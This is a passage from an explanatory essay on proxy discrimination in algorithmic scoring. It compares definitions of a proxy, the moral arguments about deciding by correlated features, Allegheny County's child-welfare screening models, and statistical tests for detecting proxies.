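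The words "at least in part" suggest a weaker reading, in which a feature is a proxy if adding S reduces its weight. The objection does not apply to this reading. In the earlier example of benefit claims, adding S reduced the weight on moving house from 0.11 to 0.05, so moving house was partly a proxy. Zip code would also be partly a proxy if adding race reduced its weight. But in real data c and d are rarely exactly zero, so almost every feature gets some of its weight from S. The weaker reading therefore needs a minimum for the share of a feature's weight that comes from S, and the definition does not give one.

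Whether one feature is a proxy for another can also depend on the other columns in the dataset. Prince and Schwarcz expect proxy discrimination mainly where S predicts the outcome and no other available data capture that link more directly. Suppose income explains the whole link between race and repayment. If the bank records income, c is zero and zip code's correlation with race does not help it predict repayment. If the bank deletes the income column, zip code becomes a partial proxy for race.

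The training method also affects which features look like proxies. When two features predict an outcome equally well, ridge regression, a common variant of linear regression, can give each of them half the weight. An auditor who removes either one will see the weight on the other double. Tschantz notes that the auditor could then conclude that either feature is a proxy for the other, and would need knowledge of the subject to decide which one is.

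### Causal paths

Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a causal definition in 2017, which Tschantz analyses. They start from a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. A proxy is a descendant of S in this graph, meaning a feature that S may affect directly or through other features, which the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. If a path continues from P to the model's prediction, there is potential proxy discrimination. There is actual proxy discrimination if, for some values p and p′,

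Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p)) ≠ Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p′))

Here Ŷ is the prediction, and do(P = p) means setting P to the value p, as in an experiment, rather than observing that value. Setting P also changes anything that P causes. Suppose a score is the sum of P and another feature, X, and each additional unit of P lowers X by one. Changing P then leaves the score the same, so there is no proxy discrimination through P even though P has a positive weight. A model that uses only X may still discriminate through P if P determines X, so deleting the column for P may not remove the discrimination.

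This account fits the common idea that people suffer discrimination when an attribute affects how others treat them. Employment gaps that result from women's childcare would count as a proxy for sex if they raised a score, because each step causes the next. A feature that correlates with sex only by chance in one dataset would not.

Features that share a cause with S do not qualify either, though some of them are good candidates for proxies. In Tschantz's example from Walmart, an employer who wants workers with low healthcare costs could favour applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other. Similarly, first names and religion both depend on a family's origins.

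The definition is also broad because race and sex affect so much of a person's life that a large part of an administrative file may descend from them. Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst choose which descendants to label as proxies, but the graph provides no basis for that choice.

### A history of discrimination

Historical accounts judge whether one feature is a proxy for another by looking at how the two came to be connected. In earlier work, Hellman proposed and then criticised a version in which one feature is a proxy for another if they correlate because of past discrimination or injustice. Zip code would qualify as a proxy for race, since discrimination in housing and lending helped to determine where Black Americans live. A sickle cell test would not qualify, because its correlation with race does not result from past injustice.

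On Johnson's 2025 account, P is a proxy when a decision-maker's use of P picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against members of the protected group. The account drops the requirement of statistical correlation, which Johnson considers a "red herring" in a passage that Hellman quotes. According to a summary in York University's YFile of an earlier talk by Johnson, the account draws on an anti-individualist view of representation. On such views, what a word or thought is about depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what is in someone's head. Similarly, a feature could be about race even if nobody who built the model was thinking of race.

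A proxy could exist without a correlation. Suppose a city once confined a minority to three districts, and lenders marked those districts as bad risks. The minority has since dispersed, and people of every group now live there in equal proportions. A lender that still marks down the districts is singling out their residents because of the old discrimination, so the district seems to remain a proxy on Johnson's account. That account can explain the lender's rule, which has no other origin. But many people would hesitate to call the rule racial discrimination today, because members of the minority are no more likely than anyone else to be refused a loan under it.

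The Facebook group raises the opposite problem. Hellman simplifies it to a support group for people with a particular genetic disease, and argues that they would seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them. Membership would then reveal their genetic risk, with no history of injustice to explain the link between the two.

### Intention

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court made the decision-maker's purpose the test. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The armed forces had excluded women from most positions, and 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of", not merely "in spite of", its adverse effect on women. In Hellman's terms, veteran status is a proxy for sex only if lawmakers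 chose it because it correlates with sex.

The same reasoning appears in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss. A company had dismissed an employee whose pension was about to vest. The Court held that years of service are distinct from age, although the two correlate. It added that pension status could be a proxy for age if an employer targeted people with a certain status because it assumed they were likely to be older. This distinguishes an employer saving money on pensions from one getting rid of older workers, even if both dismiss the same people. The reasoning also fits mid-twentieth-century redlining, in which many lenders avoided certain areas because Black people lived there.

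A test that requires intent excludes almost every proxy in machine learning, because a training algorithm selects whatever features predict the label, and usually nobody designs it to find a substitute for race. Knowing that a feature has a discriminatory effect would not be enough to show intent, at least under *Feeney*. Prince and Schwarcz are less strict and accept that an algorithm's discrimination may be intentional if someone knows about it and keeps using the algorithm.

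An official can also intend to use a feature as a proxy for S when the two do not correlate. For example, an official might reject applicants with a certain hobby in the mistaken belief that most of them belong to a particular religion. Tschantz remarks that if belief is sufficient, bigots can turn a feature into a proxy just by believing that it correlates with S.

### Five cases compared

Hellman discusses two further cases. In one, a hiring system marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. In the other, a college that may not consider race gives preference to applicants who would be the first in their families to graduate from college, because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. The table shows whether each feature counts as a proxy under each of the five accounts. Hellman states some of these results, and the others follow from the definitions.

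| Feature and protected attribute | Correlation | Predictive power from S | Causal path | History | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic disease support group; genetic predisposition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Postcode in lending; race | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Veterans' preference; sex | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Women's college; sex | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | No |
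| First-generation status; race | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |

The veterans' preference does not meet Prince and Schwarcz's test if Massachusetts only wanted to reward military service. A service record identifies veterans equally well among men and among women, so its usefulness for that purpose does not depend on sex. For the women's colleges, the result depends on how the system learned to penalize them. If it was trained on the decisions of managers who preferred men, the penalty comes from sex and would largely disappear in a model that controlled for sex. The historical result is also only probable, because women's colleges grew up when many other colleges refused to admit women, but some of their students now choose them for other reasons.

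First-generation status meets Prince and Schwarcz's usefulness condition because the college values the preference partly for its effect on the racial mix. Under *Feeney*, such a purpose is necessary to make first-generation status a proxy in law, but Hellman points out that the law does not clearly make it sufficient. US federal policy has taken a position on that question since 2025.

The correlation and causal-path accounts lead to the same answers in all five cases, but to different answers in others, such as first names and religion. First-generation status is the only feature that counts as a proxy under every account. The college uses it to help groups that have suffered discrimination, and many people who would call it a proxy would still approve of its use.

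The disagreement affects how an agency would describe its own model. Rotterdam's language variables correlated with ethnic origin, and growing up abroad could plausibly lead to weak Dutch and therefore a higher score. The city withheld the outcomes of its investigations, so it is unknown whether the variables' predictive power came from origin. They might not be proxies under a historical account, since people who went to school in another country would know less Dutch even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. There is no sign that officials chose the variables to single out migrants. The city could have found many proxies in its model or none, depending on which definition it used.

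### Hellman's argument for a normative definition

Hellman accepts that a correct description of proxies could be useful, but sees no criteria for choosing one from among the plausible candidates and cares more about a normative definition. The argument has six steps:

1. People use "proxy" for statistical, historical and intentional relationships, and each is a plausible use of the word.
2. A proxy is a concept for understanding the world and not an object in it, so there is no independent thing that one description could match better than the others.
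3. Examples do not settle the matter. When readers ask themselves whether the support group is a proxy, they are probably asking whether the insurer's use of it should be treated like the use of a genetic test.
4. This is also the question that matters in practice. To call P a proxy for S should therefore mean that a decision based on P is to be judged as if it were based on S.
5. When one thing should be treated as another depends on the activity in question.
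6. For discrimination, it depends on what discrimination is and on why the law protects some attributes and not others.

The fifth step rests on a comparison with voting. If Sarah cannot attend a club meeting and signs a form that lets Paul vote for her, Paul is her proxy, whether or not their opinions correlate. If the rules instead let the club's president choose who votes in Sarah's place, without giving her a say, they may call that person her proxy. But Hellman argues that nobody should treat the vote as Sarah's, because a vote is supposed to be an exercise of a person's own autonomy. Deciding who counts as a proxy voter therefore requires knowing what voting is for.

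The sixth step involves an old dispute about what it means to treat people worse "because" of an attribute. On one view, "because" refers to the reasons decision-makers think they have, and on another, it refers to whatever caused them to act. Hellman's example is Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates a Black applicant, Jamal, as less qualified than a white one. Jack discriminates under the second view but not the first.

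If only the reasons for choosing a feature matter, it is a proxy only when someone chose it to select for a protected attribute such as race, and machine learning models will rarely contain proxies. If causes matter, a feature with no causal connection to the protected attribute is not a proxy, but statistical, historical and intentional accounts all remain possible. The choice between them depends on why such attributes are protected.

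Hellman favours an account based on causes. She thinks race and sex need protection because treating people differently on the basis of either is especially likely to express contempt for them. On this view, a feature is a proxy if using it has a similar meaning. Wellesley is a proxy for sex because rejecting its graduates sends much the same message as rejecting women. Postcode is a less clear case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because so many people know the history of redlining. First-generation student status is not a proxy, even though the college in her example chose it for its effect on racial diversity. Hellman offers these cases only as illustrations, and someone with a different theory of discrimination would reach different results.

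The label means only that the decision-maker must meet the heavier burden of justification that applies to S, and it leaves open whether the action is wrong. The computer scientists Datta and colleagues also leave this open in their formal definition, under which a program exhibits proxy discrimination if it contains a proxy use that a "normative judgment oracle" finds inappropriate. Their algorithms can detect proxy uses but take the oracle's judgments as given.

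Johnson could resist the second and third steps. Hellman objects that Johnson tests descriptive claims with moral intuitions, because Johnson assumes that a morally dubious case must involve a significant connection to a protected group. But Johnson calls this assumption a practical heuristic and accepts that it is fallible. Doctors use pain to find injuries without defining an injury as something painful, and Johnson could likewise use moral discomfort to find cases worth explaining. A theory of representation, which philosophers developed for other purposes, would then explain those cases and might provide the independent criterion that Hellman says is missing.

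Johnson could add that Hellman's definition doesn't explain why being a proxy for race is a reason not to use a feature. People often say that a bank should not use postcode because it is a proxy for race. If "proxy for race" means "to be judged as race would be", they have given no reason. On a descriptive account, the reason is that the use of postcode is in some sense about race. Hellman can answer that the reason comes from the theory of discrimination, and that calling postcode a proxy only states the conclusion.

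Much then depends on whether the theory of representation can be defended without the moral intuitions. The support group is a hard test for the theory. Charging its members more seems dubious, so Johnson's heuristic implies a significant connection to people with the genetic predisposition. But if Hellman is right that the group would exist without any past discrimination, there is no such connection on Johnson's account. Johnson would have to say either that the heuristic fails here or that the long history of prejudice against people with hereditary illnesses explains more about the group than Hellman allows.

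### When a feature is part of the attribute

All of these accounts treat P and S as separate, but some features may be part of the attribute. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, it is hard to say whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. People also disagree about what sex includes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that a ban on sex discrimination at work also prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity, but it did not hold that "sex" includes them.

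Hellman discusses a view of this kind about race, defended by the philosopher Lily Hu. Hu argues that some of the correlations machine learning finds between being Black and other facts reveal social facts that make up what it is to be Black in a given society, not only how often something happens to Black people. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is one of these facts, a causal graph with an arrow from race to neighbourhood is misleading, because a thing does not cause its own parts.

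The omitted-variable formula has the same problem. The weight b is estimated by comparing people who differ in P but have the same S. If neighbourhood is part of race, two people from different neighbourhoods may have the same entry in the race column but differ in part of what race consists of. The calculation still works, but it separates the feature from a recorded category, not from race as Hu understands it.

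Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, supports this objection with a historical case. In 1920 a court in Oregon ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, could become a US citizen. At the time, the law restricted naturalisation to white people and people of African birth or descent. The government appealed, and the appeal court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born at Amritsar, was white. The Supreme Court ruled that he was not. The question named Thind's caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace, so these features helped determine his race. Programmers who now try to separate race from its proxies may be separating it from the features that officials once used to assign it.

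In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, Gamal concludes that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy. American courts have described ancestry and geographic location as proxies for race, but have declined to recognise discrimination by proxy in cases about pending criminal charges or hairstyles strongly associated with race. Gamal attributes this to judges' "racial common sense" and argues that the people who build algorithms now make similar decisions with little supervision.

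The objection is strongest for features such as ancestry and birthplace, which people have long used to decide who belongs to a race, and weaker for a feature such as missed appointments, which may correlate with race but hardly helps to define it. Hellman's proposal also makes the boundary between a proxy for a trait and a part of that trait less important. Under it, the law should treat wheelchair use as disability whether it is a proxy for disability or part of it. Hellman admits that this does not cover everything, because some features that Hu would include in race may not qualify as proxies under a given theory of discrimination.

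Legislatures can also define a feature as part of a protected characteristic, as the Equality Act does by including nationality in race. Under that definition, a score that takes nationality as an input uses race itself, so courts need not ask whether nationality is a proxy.

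## When deciding by a correlated feature is wrong and when it is justified

Many objections to proxies depend on an argument that extends the wrong of using a protected attribute, S, to the use of a correlated feature, P:

1. It is wrong for the state to treat people worse because of S, unless it has an especially strong justification.
2. Deciding by P shares whatever makes it wrong to decide by S.
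3. It is therefore wrong for the state to treat people worse because of P, unless it has an equally strong justification.

Few people reject the first premise. Whether the second is true depends on why it is wrong to decide by S. There are several possible reasons, and one may apply to a feature when the others don't. Even if the second premise is false for a feature, the feature can still be a bad basis for a decision. For example, a penalty for being poor may be unjust to poor people of every race.

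Suppose a county scores every family with a newborn for the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. It leaves race out of the model but includes missed appointments, the parents' use of public mental health care and any time they spent in foster care as children. Black families receive higher scores on average. In the first year, the county offers optional weekly nurse visits to the 5% of families with the highest scores. In the second year, it uses the same model and threshold to decide which families to investigate for neglect.

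### Relevance and accuracy

One explanation is that protected attributes are irrelevant. If an applicant's sex has no bearing on whether they can do a job, rejecting women is arbitrary. A proxy shares this fault if it predicts the outcome only because the labels are wrong. Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) gives the example of managers who rate women below equally good men. The county's score would have the same fault if judges removed Black children in circumstances where they left white children at home. The score would then misdirect the nurse as well as the investigator.

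An accurate proxy is relevant to the outcome, but so is the protected trait S when it helps to predict that outcome. Hellman points out that race and sex predict many things that banks, employers and governments want to know, and that the law restricts their use anyway. Irrelevance therefore cannot fully explain why using S is wrong.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended accurate generalisations in the book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). His example in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) is that most people would rather take investment advice from a retired federal judge than from a former used-car salesman. He thought generalisations become a problem when the data behind them are bad or insufficient. He regarded the New Jersey highway police's stops of Black drivers as harassment rather than evidence-based profiling, because the police had targeted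 these drivers out of racial hostility and without proper training in drug enforcement.

Schauer also compared statistical rules with the usual alternative, an official's own judgement. An official on an aeroplane might worry about a young Middle Eastern man and overlook a northern European who belongs to a right-wing militia and has just left prison after an explosives conviction. A profile that uses several well-founded factors could pick him out. Harvard Gazette (2003) reports Schauer's view that such profiles may be fairer than individual discretion. This is a good argument for the imaginary county's score if the county would otherwise choose families on a hunch.

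However, the argument does not show that every feature in the score is acceptable. If accuracy were enough, the county should add race whenever that improved its predictions. Schauer did not go that far. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) quotes his description of bans on sex discrimination as the "mandated underuse" of generalisations about gender, to compensate for people's tendency to exaggerate and overuse them. But a regression gives sex only the weight that fits the data. If human exaggeration were the only problem, there would be no reason to object to a well-fitted model that used sex openly, or to one that used its proxies.

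### Features people did not choose

Another explanation is that people should not suffer for things they did not choose. On this view, it is wrong to use a parent's time in foster care, but it seems permissible to use missed appointments. In one of Hellman's examples, a parole board considers Brett, whose father and older brother are in prison. Having relatives in prison predicts reoffending, but many people would hesitate to hold this against him.

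The distinction between chosen and unchosen attributes does not match the list of protected attributes very well. The law protects religion, which people can change, and most people accept age as a condition for a driving licence even though nobody chooses their age. Choice is also a matter of degree. For example, a parent may miss appointments because an employer changes their shifts at short notice.

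It may be more useful to ask whether a person can still change a feature. A family that can lower its score by keeping appointments has some control over how the county treats it. A record of past events gives no such control, even if the person chose those events at the time. But using a changeable feature also gives people a reason to change it. In the second year, parents who know how the score works might avoid mental health care for fear of an investigation. They have much less reason to avoid it in the first year, when a high score brings only an offer. So people's ability to change a feature counts in favour of using it only if the county would want them to change it.

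### What a decision expresses

Hellman holds that decisions based on race or sex are especially likely to demean people. On this view, using a proxy is wrong for the same reason if it has a similar meaning. Rejecting applicants because they graduated from a women's college would therefore be wrong, but using many less familiar correlations would be permissible. How the score is used also matters. Investigating a family implies suspicion, while offering a nurse need not, although some families may find the offer patronising.

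This account is hard to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs. If families never learn which features raised their scores, most of those features have no public meaning, though the pattern of decisions still could. If residents notice that investigators mostly visit Black families, they may reasonably conclude that the county regards Black parents with suspicion, whichever features it used. Their objection would then be to the whole score, and deleting one well-known proxy might not answer it.

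### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman also argues that people and institutions have a reason not to compound earlier injustice. An actor compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off. For example, Amy is more likely to die in the coming year because she is a victim of domestic abuse. A life insurer that charges her more for that reason adds a financial cost to the harm her abuser has done.

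A decision can compound an injustice even if the decision-maker does not refer to it. For example, an employer may reject Aliyah because she lacks skills that her unjustly underfunded school failed to teach her. Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him, and a lender that stops using income may use his credit history, health and marital status instead. The same discrimination has probably affected all three, so the new model may compound the injustice as much as the old one did.

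Under this explanation, using a proxy is wrong if injustice caused its correlation with S or the link between S and the outcome. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman applies the explanation to the state and argues that a sex classification should be presumptively prohibited if earlier injustice is the likely reason that sex predicts the outcome. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), for example, the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of estates. Men may well have had more business experience on average at the time, but Schauer himself attributed this to women having been steered away from business for generations. Using a proxy is permissible under this explanation if its correlations have innocent causes, such as biological differences.

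In the imaginary county, some parents were in foster care as children because adults had abused them. Investigating them because they were in foster care would compound the injustice. The nurse's visits are based on the same fact, but they would not compound the injustice because they may reduce the harm.

Hellman treats compounding an injustice as a reason against using a feature, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's behaviour results from abuse in childhood. Similarly, a serious danger to a baby could justify an investigation that relies partly on the parent's own history. The county should act on the best evidence it has about whether injustice caused the correlation, even without proof. The more likely it is that injustice was the cause, the stronger the reason against using the feature.

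Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early, and one prisoner fails because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and the state is indifferent to why he failed. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

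Eidelson suggests that Hellman's examples are persuasive for reasons other than compounding. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and an insurer that treats domestic abuse as one more actuarial variable may seem to accept the abuse. Hellman replies, in a passage Eidelson quotes, that compounding is wrong in itself and that their intuitions may simply differ.

The objection matters because many features in government scores resemble the personality test. Missed appointments, for example, might predict neglect even in a just society. The objection is weaker when the state itself committed the injustice. If the county wrongly took a mother from her parents when she was a child and now counts that placement against her, it can hardly claim that the record's origin doesn't matter.

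### Keeping a group in a subordinate position

Eidelson's own explanation is based on a decision's consequences for society. Inequality that follows a visible attribute such as race, which Eidelson calls "patterned inequality", does special damage. Employers who expect less of a group give its members less reason to acquire skills, which then makes the expectation more accurate. Where people live and socialise mostly within their own group, one person's misfortune also reduces the opportunities of others in the group. Stigma makes the rest of society less inclined to help them.

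These effects do not depend on how the pattern arose, so on this explanation a proxy can be wrong even without a history of injustice. Eidelson's example is an unnecessary height requirement that excludes women from traditionally male jobs. The objection would apply even if officials knew who would perform best, because disadvantage leaves people with fewer qualifications. Having to predict performance makes the problem worse, because the members of a disadvantaged group who would do well have less in common with other high performers and so tend to look less promising.

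The explanation also permits some rules that exclude many members of a group. Suppose a bank's strict criteria lead it to lend to few Black applicants, but under looser criteria many of the additional borrowers would go bankrupt. If the looser criteria would worsen racial inequality overall, Eidelson's argument favours the strict ones. The argument turns on the effect of the whole rule, so it matters little whether any particular feature counts as a proxy.

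*Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, by the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen, criticises the focus on groups. A disadvantage in one area may not be unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just, and group averages hide differences between individuals. Treating every such disadvantage as unjust also seems to require strict equality, which could favour making some people worse off without helping anyone. For example, the county could close its racial gap by needlessly investigating more white families. Eidelson's argument from patterned inequality avoids part of this criticism because it concerns the harm that a pattern does to individuals. Such investigations would probably do little to reduce that harm.

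### Help, penalties and the power of the state

The compounding and subordination explanations treat the county's two policies very differently. A feature that reflects past injustice can direct help to the people who suffered it, so a proxy that is unacceptable in the second year may be desirable in the first.

The line between help and penalty is not always clear, however. A nurse who sees signs of neglect may have to report them, so a high score can lead indirectly to an investigation. The parents may experience the investigation as a penalty even if it protects the child, while a decision not to investigate can spare the parents and harm the child. Calling a programme supportive does not settle the moral question, so an agency also has to know who can see the information that visitors collect and what happens to families who refuse the offer.

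The same proxy may also be harder for the state to justify than for a private company. An insurer that charged Amy the average rate might lose other customers to competitors, so Hellman suggests that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. A county has no such competitors, and a family cannot choose another child welfare agency without moving. The state may also have caused the injustice reflected in its records. Eidelson cites the philosopher Adam Hosein's argument that a state acts unjustly if it gives some of its members a reasonable sense of inferior political status. But the state, unlike an insurer, has a duty to protect children, which gives it a stronger reason to use accurate predictions.

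### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model to help screen reports of child neglect. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from the county's Department of Human Services, still describes the model as in use as of October 2026.

According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool's developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, using 800 features from administrative data, such as earlier referrals to child welfare. The tool gives each referral a score from 1 to 20 based on the probability that a judge will remove a child from home within two years. A score of 18 or more sets the default decision to "investigate" if the household includes a child under 16. A score of 12 or less sets it to "do not investigate" if all the children are at least seven. Supervisors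 can override either default, and investigators never see the score.

An early version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that label because a repeat report might not reflect serious abuse or neglect. The remaining label has a similar weakness because removal depends on decisions by caseworkers and judges. The county's web page nevertheless describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm".

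Critics object to both the inputs and the results. In seven discussion groups held by Stapleton and colleagues in 2022, 35 participants, including parents, lawyers and social workers, viewed predictive models in child welfare mostly negatively. Some thought that the models widen surveillance and perpetuate racism, that they should not use demographic factors or ZIP codes, and that the money should go to families instead. An American Civil Liberties Union analysis, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, found that the tool led to higher rates of investigation for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. Wildeman found that when child welfare caseworkers disagreed with a score, they criticised it for overemphasising historical data and lacking context, though they did not oppose algorithms on principle.

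The county replies that many of these concerns appear unjustified and that the discussion groups had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. It compares the tool with its earlier practice, much as Schauer compared profiles with individual discretion. Before 2016, screeners opened investigations in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county presumably used the model's own predictions to classify these cases by risk. An ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Greater accuracy supports using a model, but it does not settle whether the model should use every feature that improves its accuracy.

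### What the evaluations found

The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. They compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's introduction with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). The probability of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points overall, but it fell for children with low scores and rose substantially for those with high scores.

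Other policy changes and the Covid-19 pandemic make it hard to isolate the tool's effect. For example, the share of investigations that led the county to open a case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% for reports of abuse that state law requires the county to investigate, where the tool plays no role.

Two other studies examined racial gaps. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023) used Allegheny data and compared changes in the gap with changes among referrals that the tool did not affect. Grimon and Mills (2022) ran a randomised trial of a similar model in Larimer County, Colorado, which gives stronger causal evidence. The table shows how much of the initial gap between Black and white children disappeared.

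| Study | Investigation | Case opened | Child removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, Allegheny | 32% (not significant) | 92% | 100% (not significant) |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny | 46% | 91% | 73% |
| Grimon and Mills, Larimer | 50% | Not reported | Not reported |

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals in Allegheny fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. In Larimer County, the racial gap in hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 56%, which suggests that the model did not narrow the gap in investigations simply by leaving Black children in danger.

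These results are good evidence that screeners treated Black and white children more alike after the tool arrived, but weaker evidence about proxies in the score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for each child's risk score, in effect comparing Black and white children with similar scores. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, and those reports raise the families' later scores, screeners could treat everyone with the same score identically and still investigate Black families at a higher rate. The evaluation could therefore find a smaller gap even if the Civil Liberties Union was right about higher rates overall.

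On Eidelson's account, the results favour the tool over the county's earlier practice, at least if fewer unequal investigations and removals reduce patterned inequality. They don't show that the tool is better than a model without the most troubling features. On Hellman's account, the county would also need to ask why families have the records they do. A past referral might reflect real danger to a child, an unfair report or a lack of money for private help, and the strength of the objection depends on how common each of these is.

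### Hello Baby

The county also uses a risk model to offer help, so it comes close to carrying out both policies in the thought experiment. Hello Baby, launched in 2020, is a voluntary programme for families with newborns. Its model estimates a family's likelihood of becoming involved with the child welfare system, and this estimate determines which of three levels of support the family can receive. Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County* reports that the model uses 59 data points unless parents opt out.

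The designers justify using a model on the grounds that child maltreatment is relatively rare. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) note that rates tend to be low even among families who meet the simple criteria for intensive home visits. Programmes must therefore serve many families to reach the few who would otherwise have had serious problems.

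Before the launch, TalkPoverty (2019) reported that some critics expected Hello Baby to become another way for the government to police the poor. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby* describes the programme as unaffiliated with child protective services. The department's explainer for parents (2020) adds that the people who contact families receive only the families' names, phone numbers and addresses, not the records behind the selection. That protects parents' privacy at the start, but the critics' concern also covers what visitors learn later. A family that thinks this information could reach an investigator has a good reason to refuse the help, and families with the most past contact with the county may be the most likely to think so.

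## Tests that find proxies in data and in models

To judge a feature in its score, Allegheny County would need to know how much the feature reveals about race, whether it predicts removals among children of the same race, and how much it changes the score. An auditor can measure all of this, but only with a record or an estimate of the protected attribute S for the people in the data, so an agency that keeps S out of its model still needs that information to check the model for proxies.

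The simplest tests need only the features and S. Others also need the recorded outcomes, the model's code or the decisions that followed.

### How well the features reveal S

Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could recover S from a feature or set of features. The usual first check is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It can miss other patterns. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a feature for 10,000 people, 20% of whom belonged to a protected group. The group made up about 96% of the people in one narrow band of the feature's values, which held a tenth of all the people. Because this band was in the middle of the feature's range, the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02.

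Mutual information is more general. It measures how much knowing a feature X reduces uncertainty about S, on average:

I(X; S) = Σ P(x, s) log [P(x, s) / (P(x)P(s))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values of X and S. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and it rises with any pattern, including the band in the middle.

Testers usually apply both measures to one feature at a time, so they miss combinations of features that reveal S. In the earlier example of a city where district and housing type reveal S only together, both features would pass. To catch such combinations, a tester can train a classifier to predict S from all the features and test it on people who were not in the training data. A common measure of its success is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives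 an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues showed how a classifier of this kind can rule out certain disparities before anyone has built a model. They used the four-fifths rule, a guideline that the US employment regulator adopted in 1978, under which one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of another's. Suppose a model approves 40% of applicants with S = 1 and 50% of the rest, which is exactly at the limit. Anyone who saw only the decisions could guess that approved applicants have S = 0 and rejected ones S = 1. The guess would be wrong for 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, an average error of 45%. In general, a model that approves a share β of the disadvantaged group and is at or beyond the limit allows someone to guess S with an average error of at most

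1/2 − β/8

If no classifier can predict S from the features with an error this low, no model built on those features can break the rule at that approval rate. This guarantee is hard to obtain for selective programmes. If a programme accepts 5% of the disadvantaged group, the error limit is 49.4%, so the features would have to be almost useless for predicting S. A tester also can't rule out the existence of a better classifier.

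The more common error is a false alarm. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, point out that with enough inputs almost any protected attribute becomes predictable, so banning models whose inputs can predict one would rule out most machine-learned models. A high AUC shows that a model could reconstruct S, but not that any particular model does so or that anyone is worse off as a result.

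The quality of the labels affects how much a high AUC matters. Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of proxies with the AUC of a classifier for S. They raised it by adding a noisy copy of S to the features and lowered it by deleting the best predictors of S one at a time. Their experiments found that proxies and biased labels together could do far more harm than underrepresentation. They propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" that reports measures of proxies, label bias and underrepresentation. In a case study on well-known datasets, the profiles helped to predict which datasets would produce discriminatory models. An agency that finds a high AUC should therefore check how its inspectors or caseworkers produced the labels before it deletes features.

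### Small groups that averages miss

Correlation, mutual information and AUC all average over the whole population. A feature value that only a few people have contributes little to the average, even if it reveals S almost perfectly for those people. The table shows some of Sharma's results for the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark of about 48,000 people drawn from US census data.

| Value | Group | People with the value | Group's share of them | Group's share of everyone | Correlation (without sign) | AUC |
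|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in private household service | Women | 242 | 94.2% | 33.2% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| From Jamaica | Black | 106 | 92.5% | 9.6% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| From Vietnam | Asian or Pacific Islander | 86 | 97.7% | 3.1% | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| From the United States | Asian or Pacific Islander | 43,832 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.36 | 0.81 |

A tester who ranked these values by AUC would reject only the last one. But a model with a rule for people from Jamaica would in practice have a rule for a group that is more than 90% Black. Decision trees can easily learn such a rule, because a single split can separate these 106 people from everyone else.

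Sharma therefore looks at the most revealing part of a feature. The test divides the feature into regions, which may be single values such as a country or ranges such as a tenth of the population by income. It flags the feature if in any region

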